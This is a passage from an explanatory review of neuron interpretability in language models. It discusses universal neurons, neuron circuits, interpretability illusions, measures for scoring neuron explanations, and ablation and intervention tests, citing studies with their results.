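This method limits how many neurons make up a feature, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active for a token. The table Y also shows directly which tokens a feature came from. In the main experiments, the activations came from only 200 sentences written by GPT-4o-mini, ten for each of 20 concepts.

Shafran and colleagues first tested whether the features detect categories. They had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from its top tokens, then write five sentences that matched the description and five that didn't. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activations. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average for the matching sentences to the average for the others.

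More than three-quarters of the features scored above zero, but a feature unrelated to its description would score above zero about half the time. The average score in Llama was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. With natural logarithms, these scores correspond to ratios of roughly 20, 2.2 and 1.6, so in some layers the features responded only moderately more to their own concepts.

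The scores were about as good as those of Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, two large public collections of sparse autoencoders, and better than those of small autoencoders trained on the same 200 sentences. Neither comparison is quite fair. The public autoencoders had learned different concepts, and their descriptions came from another source. The small autoencoders had very little training data, and Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the training was unstable.

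The second test was steering, in which the researchers amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and for how fluent they were. The neuron groups scored higher than the autoencoders in every layer tested. They often equalled or beat a method that uses labelled sentences, subtracting the average activations for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about a concept. But their combined score for concept and fluency averaged 0.10 in Llama's first layer and at most 0.45 in the other layers for which Shafran and colleagues give figures.

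The clearest evidence about categories comes from the days of the week. In a separate dataset about time, the features for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified these sets of neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured how the model's scores for the names of the days changed. The table shows the results for three of the days.

| Amplified neurons | Score of "Monday" | Score of "Saturday" | Score of "Sunday" |
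|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all days | +5.8 | +5.4 | +4.7 |
| Monday's own | +2.0 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Saturday's own | −0.2 | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Sunday's own | −0.4 | −0.8 | +2.6 |

The shared neurons promote all the days, and each day's own neurons promote that day and mostly suppress the others. A shared neuron could therefore belong to a real category and still have nearly the same activation for "Monday" and "Sunday", because other neurons would distinguish the two.

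In a larger experiment, Shafran and colleagues applied the factorization again, this time to the features themselves, so that narrow features merged into broader ones. In Llama, the 50 tokens that a broad feature promoted most included 46 percent of the tokens that its narrower features promoted, compared with 5 percent for unrelated features.

These results show that groups of neurons can represent categories and influence the model's output. They don't show that a category requires a group, because the method assigns about 143 neurons to each feature in Llama whether or not fewer would be enough. They also don't test the claim that a layer has more features than neurons, since Shafran and colleagues never looked for more than 500 features in a layer.

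### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

One argument for interpreting neurons individually is that the nonlinear function f acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change what the layer computes. Training might therefore align some features with individual neurons. If it does, models that start from different random weights should develop some of the same neurons.

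Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this with five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting point. They ran 100 million tokens through each copy. For every neuron in the first copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated best with its own, and averaged the four correlations.

Among 98,304 candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after using a random, approximate rotation to mix the neurons within each layer of the other copies. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

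Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or 1.3 percent, had close counterparts in copies of the model trained from different random seeds. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small. They concluded that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does. Earlier work that they cite, mostly on image models, supports this. Some of those studies found that separately trained networks share broad directions but not individual neurons.

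The few universal neurons activate rarely but strongly, and most have a clear interpretation. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds most to the letter itself and less to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to a comma just before the current token, to plurals, to medical texts, or to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America.

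The place neurons are good candidates for semantic categories, but some universal neurons respond only to a token's position in the text. A high correlation between two neurons also doesn't rule out polysemy, because they could respond alike to frequent inputs and differently to rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this pattern as one explanation for near-duplicate neurons within a model.

Neurons for single words are concentrated in the first two layers, which Pichat and colleagues studied in GPT-2 XL. If GPT-2 XL also has such neurons, they could produce some of the spelling variants that may inflate the similarity of its strongest pairs.

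*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that universal neurons become more common during training and usually remain universal. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions considerably, while zeroing the other neurons' outputs had very little effect. This is surprising because the other neurons are the vast majority, and it would be worth checking in larger models.

### Circuits made of single neurons

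A second argument for neurons comes from circuits, the parts of a model that are responsible for a particular behaviour. If features were spread thinly over many neurons, a circuit of neurons should be much larger than a circuit of autoencoder features.

Arora and colleagues, who work at Transluce and Stanford University, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers ranked neurons by multiplying two numbers. The first is how much the neuron's activation changes when "parents" becomes "parent", and the second is how much a small change in that activation would affect the preference. They then kept the top neurons active, held all the others at their average activation and measured how much of the preference remained:

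faithfulness = (preference with circuit only − preference with no neurons) / (preference of full model − preference with no neurons)

"No neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with no neurons and 3.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. A good circuit should also be complete, meaning that the preference nearly disappears when the circuit's neurons are set to their averages and the rest are active.

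A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000, was nearly perfect on both measures, and circuits built with the Llama Scope autoencoders need about as many features. Earlier studies had found neurons much worse. Arora and colleagues attribute this to those studies using a less accurate ranking method and measuring the output of the feed-forward block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of these outputs.

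The test shows that a few neurons matter for the choice between "is" and "are", but the same neurons could matter for many other choices. A polysemantic neuron can belong to several small circuits, so finding a small circuit doesn't mean that each of its neurons has a category.

A second experiment used groups of neurons that come closer to categories. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that were important for this question and picked 23 whose automatic descriptions, from Choi and colleagues, seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing any of the six groups except "state" altered the model's top answer.

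One neuron's description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing that neuron's activation alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions.

So a single neuron can control a recognizable step of reasoning. But the 23 neurons were chosen for their descriptions and make up less than 10 percent of the circuit, and some fit their group only loosely. A neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say the approach still needs better ways of clustering neurons.

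In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The resulting circuits often contained neurons that correspond to natural concepts, but sparser weights also made the models less capable. How widely a category is spread across neurons may therefore depend on how the model was trained.

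## Which tests separate a real correspondence from an apparent one

A category can seem to fit a neuron, or a group of neurons, for reasons that have little to do with how the model works. The examples may all come from the top of the activation range or from one kind of text. The measure may give a wrong category the same score as the right one. Or the neuron may respond to the category even though nothing later in the model depends on that response. A chance baseline and a comparison with random directions detect some of these errors, but the others need separate tests.

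### Patterns that change with the dataset

Neuron 221 in BERT's last layer appears to respond to different subjects in different datasets. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compared the sentences that activated it most in each dataset. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, several of the top ones were about the meaning of a particular song's lyrics. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences reported events on a particular date, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

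These neurons are the 768 coordinates of BERT's last vector, not feed-forward neurons. Each neuron has one activation per sentence, taken from a marker that BERT adds to the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, the novels, a random sample of Wikipedia, and Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset.

Annotators saw ten sentences at a time and marked any that shared a pattern. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not how the ten had been chosen.

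| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top sentences clearly had more in common than random ones. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern among the top ten sentences doesn't show that the neuron is special. The patterns also depended on the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

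Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to the arrangement of the sentence vectors. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to include several from the same cluster. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so each has different clusters at its edge. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one found 0.56 per set and another found 1.6.

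The result is for sentence vectors in one layer of BERT, and other kinds of neuron may be less affected. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one specific next token should behave more consistently. Its prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of a large mixed collection of text. Geva and colleagues' patterns come only from Wikipedia, so they may well describe how a model trained on Wikipedia normally behaves but might not hold for one trained on more varied text.

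### Sampling the whole activation range

Adding datasets doesn't help if researchers look only at the strongest activations in each. To sample the whole range, they can divide a neuron's activations into intervals, draw the same number of inputs from each, and have someone who can't see the activations judge whether each input fits the category. Suppose a neuron's activation exceeds 2 on 10,000 tokens in a large text, and the judgments are as follows.

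| Activation | Tokens in this interval | Share that are birds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 6 to 8 | 400 | 60% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,500 | 20% |
| 2 to 4 | 8,000 | 5% |

The intervals contain 90, 240, 300 and 400 birds, or 1,030 in total, so about 90 percent of the tokens are something else, even though the top interval alone would suggest a bird neuron. Averaging the four percentages would give 44 percent birds, which is far too high because the intervals contain different numbers of tokens.

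Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each of four datasets into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a single word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. If the five frequencies were in random order, this would happen in 2 of 120 cases, or 1.7 percent. It happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9 percent in all four.

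Most of the trends therefore did not appear in every dataset. But 1.9 percent is still far more than chance would produce, because four independent datasets would all show a trend by chance only about once in 13 million cases, so some directions do seem to follow the same property in all four. The words with the most such trends were mainly grammatical ones, such as "can", "is" and "are", rather than names of things. A steady trend can be very slight, so these figures don't measure how closely activation follows the word.

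### Measures that reward the wrong category

Even with a good sample of inputs, a poor measure can fail to show that a category is wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures by introducing errors into correct labels. Their missing-labels test removes a random half of the labels, which makes the category too narrow. Their extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs until twice as many have it, which makes the category too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases.

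An example with a rare category shows why many measures don't separate a real correspondence from an apparent one. Suppose a text has 100,000 tokens, 100 of them refer to birds, and a neuron is active on exactly those 100. The table compares the correct label for this neuron with three wrong ones.

| Tokens with the label | Accuracy | ROC area | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 birds | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
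| 50 of the birds | 99.95% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| All the birds and 100 random tokens | 99.90% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 100 chess terms | 99.80% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The chess label is useless, but it agrees with the neuron on 99,800 tokens because nearly all tokens are neither chess terms nor birds. The ROC area is poor for the chess label, but it hardly changes when half the birds lose their label, because those 50 birds are a tiny fraction of all unlabelled tokens. F1 and correlation fall in all three cases.

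Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on simulated neurons that matched a category perfectly, and on real units from image and language models. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90 percent of the neurons in every test. The next table shows the share of real units for which the score fell.

| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
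|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Share of active inputs in the category | 98.7% | 0% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five measures passed, including the three at the top of the table. The fourth is intersection over union, the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and belong to the category, divided by the number that do either. It always ranks labels in the same order as F1. The fifth is the cosine between a neuron's list of activations and the list of labels, which differs from the cosine between embeddings. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that this cosine depends heavily on a neuron's average activation. In a separate test on neurons with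 known functions, ordinary correlation was best at picking out the correct label.

The bottom row matters most for OpenAI's explanation score, which is a correlation on a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts. In the bird example, a sample of 25 top tokens and 25 random ones would include one of the 100 wrongly labelled tokens only about 2.5 percent of the time. Otherwise, the broad label would score exactly as well as the correct one. The random excerpts help detect very vague descriptions, but rarely one that is too broad by a few rare words.

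The difference in mean activation does not reveal when a label is too narrow. If a neuron responds to birds, a label that covers only half of them still separates very active tokens from mostly inactive ones. Avrahamy and colleagues used a test of this kind when they checked whether activations were higher on texts that matched a description, so a description that is too narrow could easily pass.

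Rank correlation fails on a large text because most inputs neither activate the neuron nor belong to the category, and small differences in activation among these inputs dominate the ranking. A comparison among a neuron's 100 core tokens avoids this problem, so rank correlation can still be a good choice there.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. A measure can be sensitive to wrong labels and still give a misleading result if the labels are unreliable or the text contains few examples of the category.

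### Looking for both kinds of error

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* looks for two kinds of error in 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had explanation scores of at least 0.8. The first is a category member that leaves the neuron inactive. To find these, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each. The second is an input that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description. To find these, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fits. A manual check found over 95 percent of the sentences valid.

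On average, 64 percent of the phrases that fit a description activated its neuron, and 50 percent of the phrases that activated the neuron fit the description. The researchers call these figures precision and recall, respectively, but the names are swapped when the neuron is treated as a classifier for the category. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons, so the descriptions reflected a real correspondence but were often wrong. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week stayed inactive in a sentence about Thursday and activated in one about Philadelphia.

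This test is stricter than needed to check whether strong activation marks a category. It counts any activation above zero, so a faint response to an unrelated word counts as much as a strong one. A higher threshold would probably exclude many unrelated words, but also some members of the category. Testing several thresholds would show whether the descriptions are wrong or apply only to strong activations.

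The researchers also trained classifiers on several neurons from the same layer. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons whose descriptions resembled the one under test, but it reached 0.69 with 16 random neurons, so most of the information was available without choosing neurons by their descriptions. This fits the view that groups of neurons represent categories, although a trained classifier can combine many weak clues that have little to do with the category.

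### Information that the model does not use

A neuron can follow a category closely without affecting what the model predicts. The simplest check is to ablate the neuron, which means fixing its activation at zero or at its average, and measure how the output changes. If the output gets worse, the model uses the neuron for something, but not necessarily for that category.

Activation replacement is a more specific test. After "The year after 2023 is", a good model predicts "2024". Researchers can run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record a neuron's activation, and substitute it for the neuron's activation on the first text. If the prediction changes to "2001", the neuron carries the year. If it changes to "the", the replacement has disturbed the model without showing that the neuron carries the year.

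If a neuron has the same activation for "tobacco" and "Croatia", replacing one activation with the other changes nothing in the model, however different the meanings are. Later layers can therefore distinguish the two words only with information from outside that neuron.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* replaced neurons' activations in tasks involving numbers, verb tense, time expressions and capital cities. The neurons were chosen by OpenAI's descriptions, by how selectively they activated on the relevant words, or at random. Except in the number task, replacing the activations of neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as replacing those of random neurons. Choosing neurons by their activations produced a much larger effect. In the first layer, the best 20 percent of neurons accounted for 80 percent of the effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons.

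The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, but other neurons may carry the same information and compensate. A single neuron can matter, as Arora and colleagues showed with a neuron for state capitals in Llama.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) examines the difference between information a network encodes and information it uses. A network encodes information if a classifier can recover it from the activations, and uses it if changing those activations changes the output in the corresponding way. For example, changing the neurons for tense should turn "makes" into "made", but not into "prepared".

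"On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models" studies grammatical properties, such as gender and tense, in the multilingual models M-BERT and XLM-R. The neurons are again coordinates of the vectors between layers. The paper ranks these coordinates by their relevance to each property in three ways, then tests each ranking with classifiers and interventions.

Classifier accuracy was a poor measure of how well the neurons had been ranked. In some cases, one classifier was more accurate with the neurons ranked least relevant than another was with those ranked most relevant. The more accurate classifier also did comparatively well on random labels, which suggests that it had partly memorized the words. High accuracy can therefore be due more to a powerful classifier than to well-chosen neurons.

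In the interventions, setting coordinates to zero had surprisingly little effect. In most cases, about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 could be zero without any change in the error rate. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words or meaningless punctuation. Antverg and Belinkov had more success when they shifted each chosen coordinate towards its average for the opposite label:

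new value = old value + α · (average for new label − average for old label)

For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates, with a larger factor α for higher-ranked ones, changed 49 percent of the predicted words. In 37 percent of all predictions, the result was the same word with a different gender. Setting 50 coordinates to zero caused errors in only 1 percent of predictions, and none of them were changes of gender. So a failed ablation is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a property.

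The ranking that was best for small sets in the classifier tests did comparatively poorly here. A simple ranking by differences in average activation was less accurate with classifiers but changed the intended property more often in M-BERT. The information a model encodes therefore overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not the same. However, α could be as high as 8, which moves a coordinate by eight times the difference between the two averages. Such values may be rare in normal text, so the experiment is better evidence of the effects these coordinates can have than of their usual effects.

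### What studies of high activations leave out

The tests so far mostly treat an inactive neuron as one that contributes nothing. This is correct for networks whose activation function turns every negative input into zero. But the activation functions in GPT-2 (GeLU) and Llama (SiLU) turn moderately negative inputs into small negative outputs, which later layers can use.

In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied neurons whose pre-activations, the totals that enter the nonlinear function, are far from normally distributed. These neurons tend to have very different pre-activations for similar inputs. Kong and colleagues tested the effect of setting only the negative pre-activations to zero in the 1 percent of neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B that deviated most from a normal distribution.

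As one control, they did the same to a random 1 percent of neurons. As another, they did it to the 40 percent whose totals were closest to a normal distribution, because this worsened the model's general text prediction by about as much. The table shows accuracy in percent. Both grammar tests require the model to prefer a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one, so guessing would give 50.

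| Neurons with negative totals set to zero | Grammar (TSE) | Grammar (BLiMP) | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| 1% furthest from normal | 55.2 | 77.5 | 69.9 |
| 40% closest to normal | 85.9 | 81.5 | 63.3 |
| Random 1% | 84.1 | 81.1 | 73.9 |

On TSE, which concentrates on a few constructions such as subject-verb agreement, the model's accuracy fell almost to chance. Intervening on the larger control group did more damage to performance on the tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but none on grammar. Results for the Mistral model were similar. In Qwen3-8B, TSE accuracy fell only from 84.8 to 78.6, and both interventions lowered the average of the other tests by about 2 points, so the damage was less specific to grammar.

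One neuron in the smaller model Pythia-1.4B suggests how such a neuron works. It gives very different totals to similar inputs for "for" and "the". In eight of the ten input pairs that it separates most, both totals are negative. The GeLU turns a total of −0.7 into −0.17 and a total of −3 into −0.004, so later layers still receive different values.

The sign of a neuron's output matters as well as its size. When Kong and colleagues made the negative outputs positive in the top 2 percent of Llama's neurons, the model's perplexity rose from 6.5 to 2,277. But removing these neurons' positive totals did more damage than removing their negative ones, so high activations are a reasonable place to start.

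The experiment shows that a neuron's strongest activations can give an incomplete picture of its function. Geva and colleagues' top 25 prefixes and Pichat and colleagues' core tokens would miss a distinction among a neuron's negative values. A description based on them may be correct for high activations, but it doesn't justify treating the rest of the range as noise. The experiment concerns grammar in a small, selected set of neurons, so it doesn't show that negative values represent categories of meaning.

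Activation proximity is also a problem to measure below zero, where the GeLU dips and different totals can produce the same activation. For example, −0.2 and −1.63 both give −0.084. Studies that cover the whole range should therefore also compare the totals before the GeLU is applied. Otherwise, two tokens could appear close only because of the function's shape.

### Which tests the main studies have passed

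The table summarizes how the evidence for each view fares. "Both errors" means testing for category members that the neuron or group fails to respond to and for inputs outside the category that it responds to. The results for OpenAI's descriptions in the last two columns come from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

| View | Study | Beyond the strongest activations | Both errors | Effect on output |
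|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong activation marks a category | Geva and colleagues | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Strong activation marks a category | OpenAI | Partly, with random excerpts | Often failed | Failed, except for numbers |
| Strong activation marks a category | Gurnee and colleagues | Some neurons passed | Some neurons passed | Passed for a few neurons |
| Meanings converge at the top | Pichat and colleagues | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |
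| One neuron, several categories | Haider and colleagues | Mixed; labels often overlap | Mixed | Passed for many coordinates at once |
| One neuron, several categories | Avrahamy and colleagues | Partly, with new texts | About half or more passed a lenient test | Partly |
| Categories belong to groups | Dalvi and colleagues | Not applicable | Tested only for outside inputs | Not attempted |
| Categories belong to groups | Shafran and colleagues | Partly, with new texts | Most passed a lenient test | Passed for days of the week |
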